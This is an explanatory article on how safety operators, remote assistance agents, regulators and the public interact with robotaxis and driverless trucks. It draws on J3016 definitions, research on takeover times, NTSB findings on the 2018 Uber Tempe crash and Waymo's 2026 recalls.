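# How people supervise, assist and share public space with autonomous vehicles and robots

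## Which people are involved when a machine drives itself in public

Autonomous vehicles are road vehicles whose software can steer, brake and monitor the road without a human driver. The best known are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in cities. Driverless trucks and small delivery robots also use public space. All of these machines still depend on people. Company staff watch, advise or recover them, officials direct and regulate them, and everyone else on the street has to share it with them.

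An invented but ordinary trip shows who is involved. A passenger in San Francisco orders a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and it arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. A few streets later, a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car's software sends a question to a remote assistant, an employee in an operations centre who views the scene on a screen and answers. A pedestrian waiting to cross looks for a driver's face but doesn't see one. At the next junction, the traffic lights have failed and a police officer is directing traffic by hand. If the car gets stuck there, a field crew comes to move it.

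Regulators decide where driverless cars may go. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and, a day later, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, oversees recalls and investigates defects. It opened one investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

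### What the machine does and what it leaves to people

Engineers and regulators mostly describe this division of work using terms from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), this task includes controlling the vehicle's forward and sideways motion, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable to others, for instance with its lights or horn. It does not include choosing a destination.

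An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. A feature that steers well but relies on a driver to watch the road is not an ADS. Emergency braking is not one either because it acts only briefly.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work: places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. A company can change this domain. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explained that Waymo withdrew freeway rides in every city that had them after the California order, and that the same restriction is now the temporary remedy for a nationwide recall over closed freeway lanes. The cars kept their sensors and city routes.

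When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) avoid calling this condition "safe" because the remaining risk may still be higher than people accept. For example, if a car stops in a live traffic lane, the drivers behind it still have to react.

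J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how much of the dynamic driving task the machine performs, and three of these levels are relevant to this section.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the system at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Performs the whole dynamic driving task within its operational design domain | Stay ready to drive and take over when the system issues a request |
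| 4 | Performs the whole task within its domain and reaches a minimal risk condition unaided | Nothing, while the system is driving |

Between Levels 2 and 3 the duty to watch the road passes to the machine. Between Levels 3 and 4 the duty to rescue a failing trip passes to it as well. Only systems at Level 3 and above count as an ADS, and a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat is a Level 4 vehicle. (Level 5 would be the same thing with no limit on conditions.)

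A vehicle's automation level describes what its designers built, regardless of who is on board. Waymo keeps its passenger service off freeways but has continued to test on them with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel" (quoted in Kelety). These specialists are safety operators, who watch the system and must take over when it errs. The technology is still Level 4, but the operator's job is very close to that of a Level 2 driver. The level alone does not determine who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

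### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes what a person is doing at a given moment. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot proceed until they act. A person is *on the loop* when the machine proceeds by itself while they watch and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* when the machine proceeds with nobody watching.

One vehicle can pass through all three states in a single trip. Brettin and colleagues describe a common case in which an automated vehicle reaches a construction site that its ADS cannot handle, calls a remote operator, drives through with the operator's help, and then disconnects and continues alone. People are out of the loop before the construction site, and the operator is in the loop while the vehicle stands and waits for an answer. The operator's role during the drive through the site depends on the equipment. An operator who approves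 a path and then follows the vehicle's progress, with the means to stop it, is on the loop, while one who drives it with a wheel and pedals is in the loop throughout. Everyone is out of the loop again once the connection closes.

The statement that a robotaxi service "has a human in the loop" conveys little unless it specifies which human is involved, when, and with what power. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. They respond to requests from the automated driving system, which can use or reject their advice, so a car may wait for a person's answer and then not follow it.

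The other consequence is that, if a request has to come from the ADS, a person gets involved only when the software registers a difficulty. Mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request. Waymo's freeway recall covers an error of this general kind, in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. None of the eleven involved a collision or an injury.

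### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote work. In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the vehicle can continue its trip. In remote driving, a distant person performs in real time part or all of the dynamic driving task, which includes braking, steering and accelerating.

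In practice, remote assistance differs from remote driving in what the vehicle's software still has to do. An assistant might tell the vehicle that an unidentified object is an empty bag, interpret a road worker's gesture, or authorise a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed. The software still works out the steering and speed, which a remote driver would supply directly. Shi and colleagues base their proposal on a similar distinction, separating the two roles by how the vehicle's system processes what the control centre sends. They did this because earlier schemes sorted remote work by features such as who started the contact or how often it happened, without tying these features to the exchange between person and machine.

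Some actions fit neither category. Shi and colleagues note that other researchers use the term "remote intervention" for commands that override the ADS without driving the vehicle: releasing it to start, ordering a safe stop, switching the system off, or sounding the horn. Remote monitoring, which means observing data from the vehicle, comes before or alongside all of these and does not by itself change the vehicle's motion. Under J3016, a "remote driver" may sit inside the vehicle, as long as they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the vehicle's built-in controls, whereas several other bodies define a remote driver as someone outside the vehicle.

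The wider vocabulary is inconsistent. The industry group 5GAA uses "indirect control" and "direct control" for what SAE calls assistance and driving. A United Nations working document uses "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance, while some researchers use it only for dispatching cars and talking to passengers. SAE avoids "teleoperation" because the literature defines it inconsistently. Job titles vary too. Waymo employs remote assistance agents, its competitor Zoox has tacticians, and "remote vehicle assistance agent" is also in use. A title doesn't reliably show what its holder can do to a moving car, and critics dispute whether some of these assistants are really drivers.

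The definitions also leave a gap where companies most want remote help. Under J3016, an ADS should perform a fallback when it leaves its operational design domain, but Brettin and colleagues observe that the standard does not directly address remote work outside that domain. In their construction-site example, the vehicle is already outside the conditions its ADS was built for. If the connection then degrades, the operator cannot control the vehicle properly and the ADS may be unable to stop it sensibly. They propose a stricter limit, allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out a suitable stopping manoeuvre by itself.

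### What teamwork would require

To supervise a machine, a person must be able to see what it is doing and correct it. Human-machine teaming requires more of both the person and the machine. The psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues set out the requirements in a 2004 paper, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, which dealt with automation in general and appeared years before any robotaxi service. They argued that joint work starts from an agreement, often unspoken, to pursue a shared goal and to give warning when one party can no longer do its part.

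That agreement depends on three things. *Mutual predictability* means that each party can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan its own. A remote assistant, for example, needs to know what the car will do with an answer. *Directability* means that one party can change what the other is doing when conditions or priorities change. *Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties know they share. It goes out of date as the situation changes, so they have to keep repairing it.

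Waymo deliberately limits directability by letting the ADS reject the assistant's advice. There is a fair case for this, because the assistant joins partway through a scene and sees it over a network connection, while the car's sensors are at the scene, and a mistaken instruction should not send a car into a cyclist. The drawback is that an assistant who has understood the scene correctly cannot overrule the ADS. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant and the ADS are each wrong, which can't be determined from a definition.

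A second Waymo recall suggests that common ground is even harder to establish. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Most human drivers would assume that an officer who disappears behind a passing truck is still there and that the last signal still applies. The officer had good reason to expect the car to behave the same way. Waymo completed a software update for such situations on 6 November 2026.

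### Why the street is harder than a factory or a mine

Robots worked near people long before robotaxis did, but usually in places where the owner controlled who could enter. Much of the safety in these places comes from managing the people around the machine. A factory can put a robot behind a fence and cut its power when someone opens the gate. A mine that runs driverless haul trucks can keep outsiders away, train everyone who enters and fit other vehicles with tracking devices.

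The people a driverless vehicle meets on a public street have had no training with it. They may not know what it is about to do, or even that it has no driver, and they have as much right to the road as it does. A child outside a school is a clear example. Road workers and police officers are professionals, but they are trained for their own work, and a robotaxi company cannot make them learn how its software behaves. None of these people has entered the kind of agreement that Klein and his colleagues took as the starting point of teamwork.

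California ordered Waymo's cars off freeways because they kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", according to a department spokesperson quoted by Kelety. A mine operator with that problem could clear the area of people, but the people on the freeway had to stay, so the department removed the cars.

None of this shows that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo claims they are safer, and Rivers cites its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving, so a road worker can't use it to predict whether the next car will respond correctly to a row of cones.

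### How many vehicles there are

Waymo supplies most of the public record, and recall filings give the best counts of its fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo owns all the recalled vehicles and determines which ones a recall covers by checking their driverless capability and software. A recall of every car with the system therefore gives a nearly complete count of the fleet, though it doesn't show how many cars are on the road on a given day.

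In January 2026 NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles had Waymo's fifth-generation system. By June the fifth-generation figure had risen by about a quarter to 3,871, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers takes to be the entire US fleet. That total includes sixth-generation cars, so some of the increase since June may come from counting them.

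By its own count, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, when it had 3,000 vehicles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents included its Event Response Team, which deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by late October. In California, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Ride totals count only customers, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. On those miles, a pedestrian or police officer who needs something from the car has nobody inside to ask.

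## The person on board who must watch and take over

A safety operator, like those in Waymo's freeway tests, only watches for most of a shift but may have to take over within a few seconds. Research on automation, much of it done before these cars existed, suggests that this is harder than driving. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash.

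### Why watching is harder than driving

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in process industries, where a computer runs the plant and a person stands by in case of trouble. She wrote that designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible. They then leave the operator whatever nobody could work out how to automate, including the job of noticing when the automation fails.

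People are bad at watching an autonomous vehicle and taking over when needed because their attention fades. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research on vigilance, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. A city street is busier than such a display, so half an hour is not an exact limit for safety operators. But they may go days without seeing the kind of software error they are watching for.

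When a system rarely fails, operators tend to trust it and monitor it poorly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, calls this automation complacency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also reviews research that found people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so as the software improves, the operator becomes more likely to miss its next mistake. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, similarly argues that as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it tend to have less situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next.

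People who only monitor a system also lose skill at operating it. According to Bainbridge, a plant operator who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced. That operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Safety operators probably lose less skill because most also drive ordinary cars, although that driving gives them little practice at emergency manoeuvres.

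An operator who has been watching rather than controlling is also less aware of what has happened recently. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A driver builds up this kind of knowledge by driving. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on what they can see at that moment.

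Her last difficulty has no obvious solution. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can't follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In a car, that mostly means noticing that the car should already have started to slow down.

### What happens in a takeover

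Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead and the automated system has not reacted. The driver first has to notice the problem, either from an alert or from the road itself. They look up, if they were looking elsewhere, and work out what the object is and whether it is moving. They decide whether to brake or steer, and may need to check the next lane first. Then they move their hands and feet to the controls and act. In one experiment, moving the arms from another task back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the alert.

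*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the alert, or from the start of a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The experiments supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions, and these averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

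The standard deviation measures how much the averages differed between conditions, so it cannot show how many drivers would take longer than, say, four seconds. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they reasonably used some of that time. Conditions with a high risk of collision averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds for those with little urgency.

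At 65 mph a car travels about 29 metres per second. A driver who needs 3 seconds to take over covers 87 metres before starting to brake or steer. Stopping then takes another 60 metres under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared.

To see what lengthens or shortens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
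|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Any alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

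The results for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer studies each and are less certain than the others.

Real takeovers are probably slower than these averages suggest. In most of the experiments, people took over more than once, and practice made them faster. The averages also left out participants who never responded and so would have crashed. But only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond less urgently because they know that nothing can hurt them. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe amount of warning because crashes depend on the slowest responses. They summarise earlier reviews that did give figures. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

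In some of the experiments, people under time pressure took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 45 mph, the speed limit. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

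The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB timeline shows that the software then repeatedly reclassified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
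| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of someone moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings, and the operators told investigators they often saw them.

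The software finally recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car didn't brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, which it called action suppression, for situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The pause gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. If the danger remained after the pause, the software would brake as hard as it was permitted to if that could prevent the collision. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

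The car had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. The two companies said their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, so its results deserve some caution. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports them. In that test, the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

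A camera facing the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, showed that she looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last time was about 6 seconds before impact, and she looked up again about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Records from a video service showed that her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

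According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is probably right, but the margin is small. Urgent takeovers in the pooled experiments took 2.25 seconds on average, and the participants knew that researchers were testing them. A careful operator who reacted slowly might still have hit her.

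### Who was supervising the operator

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

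Until the autumn of 2017, Uber tested with two people in each car, one watching the road and one recording events on a laptop. It then removed the second person, which let it put more cars on the road, and gave the remaining operator a tablet. The operator now had to look away from the road to record events. While the car was driving, the tablet showed its route and movement, which would not have helped an operator see that the software could not reliably identify an object ahead.

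Uber banned phones and had cameras that could catch people using them. Its Tempe centre employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Uber could not produce records showing when it had checked for phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It did find 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained the others. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

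Research on vigilance predicts that some people who watch a reliable machine for hours will find something else to do, and Uber already had 18 examples of this. The research doesn't excuse streaming a television show, which is a choice.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez, the car's safety operator, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and is the only person convicted of a crime over the crash. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

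### What Uber changed and how well such remedies work

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. It also put a second person back in the car, added a camera that tracked the operator's gaze, shortened shifts and retrained its staff. The NTSB supported these changes but had no comparison of crash rates before and after. The case for them is therefore based mostly on reasoning and on experiments done for other purposes.

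**Two-person crews.** A second person may spot a hazard that the first has missed, and their presence discourages the first from watching television. Under Uber's earlier arrangement, however, the second person spent much of the time on a laptop instead of watching the road. The new rules explicitly required the person in the passenger seat to act as a second monitor as well as record events. This remedy is expensive because it doubles the crew for every test mile.

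**Gaze monitoring.** Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Seven of Vasquez's 23 downward glances in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 seconds, so a system with a three-second threshold could have caught her repeatedly before she reached Herzberg. It would not have flagged the other 16. It also can't detect whether someone who is facing the road has noticed what is there. Bainbridge saw a similar weakness in having plant operators keep a log to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

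**Shift limits.** Operators could previously drive for up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after 4.5. Uber cut this to 4 hours in the driver's seat, with a break after 2. This should reduce fatigue, but fatigue was not a factor in the Tempe crash, which happened 39 minutes into the drive on public roads. Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes into that drive. Even the new two-hour stint is four times as long as the half-hour in Bainbridge's account.

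**Alerts and training.** In the experiments, sound or vibration worked better than a light on a screen. But the software must recognise the danger before it can alert the driver, and in Tempe it did so only 1.2 seconds before the crash, less than half the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that preparing and training drivers would help more than inventing new kinds of alert. Bainbridge had similarly argued that the most successful automated systems in industry may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Simulators, however, can't prepare anyone for a fault that nobody has thought of.

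Uber also made the car less dependent on the operator, which may have mattered more than any of this. It removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking even when a crash was unavoidable, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. The software began to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision.

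A test car travelling at 45 mph can fail within a few seconds. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require every company testing automated vehicles to submit a safety assessment that included its plans for keeping operators attentive. These assessments were voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

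### The people doing this job now

Owners of cars with Level 2 automation do this job too, but without the training, shift limits or a supervisor. Tesla sells its most advanced version as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), where "Supervised" means that the customer must monitor the car. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation had contributed to Level 2 crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to detect more effectively whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they weren't.

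Robotaxi companies also seat their monitors in different places. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, it put the monitor on the passenger side, out of reach of the pedals. A monitor there can notice a hazard as quickly as a driver could but can't drive the car normally, and so must rely on whatever other means of stopping it the company has provided.

Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. The figure comes from federal workplace-safety data that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Without the number of hours the drivers worked, the figure can't show whether the job is more dangerous than driving a taxi. Current Zoox test drivers said that their modified Toyota SUVs were still braking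 too hard in July 2026, often because the system had detected something that wasn't there.

Uber's one-second pause was meant to avoid this kind of false alarm. Braking at every suspected obstacle will sometimes injure the person inside, but waiting for confirmation may mean hitting someone outside. Better perception reduces both risks, but until it arrives engineers have to choose how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the car brakes. A hard stop can also injure the person inside when it is correct. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked for children in its path.

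Another Waymo driver was hurt when the car unexpectedly reversed and the spinning steering wheel caught his hand, bending it until he heard a crack. Uber used to tell its operators to keep their hands hovering just above the wheel. That position lets them take over faster, but it leaves their fingers next to a wheel that the software can turn without warning.

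## How a driverless vehicle asks a remote person for advice

A remote assistant waits for a vehicle to request advice, responds, and moves on to the next vehicle, whereas a safety operator has to spot the machine's mistakes unaided. Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from seven companies' replies to Senator Edward Markey, who asked them in February 2026 to explain it. Six of them (Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro) said that their staff give advice and do not drive. The seventh, Tesla, lets its staff drive a stranded car at low speed as a last resort.

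### One request from start to finish

The vehicle starts the exchange. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of why one of Aurora's driverless trucks might ask for help. A Motional robotaxi might ask when it meets odd traffic controls at a pickup area, and it normally stops or slows to a crawl first. Waymo's cars sometimes ask as an extra check, even when the automated driving system could confidently proceed.

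The vehicle's message contains a question, and at Motional it also includes the context and a plan for the agent to consider. Waymo's software sends each request to a free agent in a shared pool who is certified for that type of question. Agents' accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use.

The agent then looks at the scene. According to Zoox's letter, its tacticians can see and hear what the ADS perceives and see its planned next move. Motional gives its agents data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Some Waymo agents must have an interior view, since their tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean.

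At Waymo, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's thinking time. The ADS stays in control of the car while it waits and keeps working on the problem. Waymo claims in its letter that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. If so, the number of requests would greatly overstate how often people influence the driving. No company would give Markey that number.

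The ADS checks advice against the current scene before acting on it. Waymo described a case in which an agent suggested a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed rejoining traffic, and the car did so. After helping a car, a Waymo agent returns to the pool of agents. May Mobility's software can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

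Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody responds to a request for advice, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional can send field staff if remote advice doesn't free a stuck vehicle.

The companies also keep records. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and links the session to that person's user identity. May Mobility writes every proposal into the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens. Motional uses reviewed plans as training data so that its vehicles will need less help. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

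### What an agent can send back

In the simplest case, the car asks the remote agent a factual yes-or-no question, such as whether a traffic signal is working or whether a passenger has left. The agent does not tell the car what to do, but the answer may determine what the car does next.

An approval goes further, because the agent permits or refuses a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes. May Mobility explained that its agents may approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so an approval can let the vehicle do something it would not do alone.

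An agent can propose a maneuver of their own by suggesting a path. In one of Motional's examples, the agent asks for two successive lane changes to take a vehicle around a blocked pickup area instead of waiting for it to clear. The ADS still has to find gaps in traffic and work out the steering.

An agent may use several of these tools, as well as a telephone, during one event. NTSB investigators found that after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

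### Who gives the advice

The six companies' answers to Markey varied widely in detail. Nuro, which develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles, said only that its agents provide "limited, structured input".

| Company | What agents may send | Where they work | Driving licence | Training | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Facts, suggested paths | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | Local (US or Philippine) | Certificate for each type of request; all agents recertify every six months | About nine hours; agents can log out when tired |
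| Zoox | Assessments of the scene, suggested paths | Several US centres | Required | Extra training when tools or service areas change | Regular breaks; hours not given |
| Aurora | Information or advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US, with five years of driving history | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days at a time |
| May Mobility | Approvals, suggestions | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | Simulation, then live vehicles off and on public roads | 7 hours 45 minutes; a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |
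| Motional | Approvals, suggested paths, orders to move or stop | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days, including closed-course practice | Not given |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | United States | US, with a clean record | Structured qualification programme | Fatigue programme; hours not given |

Markey objected most strongly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because road rules differ from place to place. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in the local rules and leaves the most complex work to its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States.

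How much a driving licence matters depends on the question the agent is answering. Nobody needs a licence to judge whether a cabin is empty, but an agent deciding whether a school bus is loading should know what its lights and stop arms mean. Waymo's separate certificates could suit the work better than a general driving licence if the tests are demanding, but Waymo has not published the tests.

Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while Uber limited its safety operators to 4 hours in the driver's seat after the Tempe crash, but the two limits aren't quite comparable because an Aurora specialist answers separate requests and does not have to watch a road continuously. Aurora also trains its specialists to manage fatigue, promises not to punish those who report it, and requires them to leave their workstations during breaks. Still, a specialist who has waited through a quiet night may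 not be at their best when a request arrives. None of the letters gives error rates by hour of the shift, which would help show whether 12 hours is too long.

May Mobility's agents complete a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses their fitness for work. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. It also screens applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which makes sense because agents may have to interpret a signal on a screen.

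Waymo and Motional measure both how quickly and how well agents handle requests. A quick answer improves safety when the waiting car is blocking a lane, but measuring speed also gives an unsure agent a reason to answer anyway. Waymo counters this incentive by immediately withdrawing the certificate of an agent who makes a mistake and requiring retraining, but only once someone has found the mistake.

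### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives an unusually detailed, though preliminary, public account of a case in which a remote person gave a driverless vehicle the wrong answer.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students. It turned on its flashing red lights and extended two stop arms, stop signs that swing out from its side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier separating opposing traffic, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

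An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.

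A Waymo car and five vehicles with human drivers passed the bus illegally, but none of them hit anyone. The Waymo car had already done the right thing before it asked a remote person for advice.

Why the agent answered "No" is still unknown, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture. A missing licence seems unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines. An outdated picture would require a much longer delay than the fraction of a second Waymo reports for its connections, unless the picture was taken before the bus switched on its lights. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing traffic prompted the car's question. That traffic may also have misled the agent, since a bus looks as if it isn't loading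 when other drivers ignore it.

The prompt's wording could also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have answered either one. Strobing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so an agent who glanced at the wrong moment, or looked at a still image, could have seen a bus with its lights off.

### The recall and what came after it

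Since the start of the school year, Austin's school district had been reporting Waymo cars for illegally passing its buses. A software defect was the known cause of many of these violations, and no evidence links them to remote advice. Waymo gives its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

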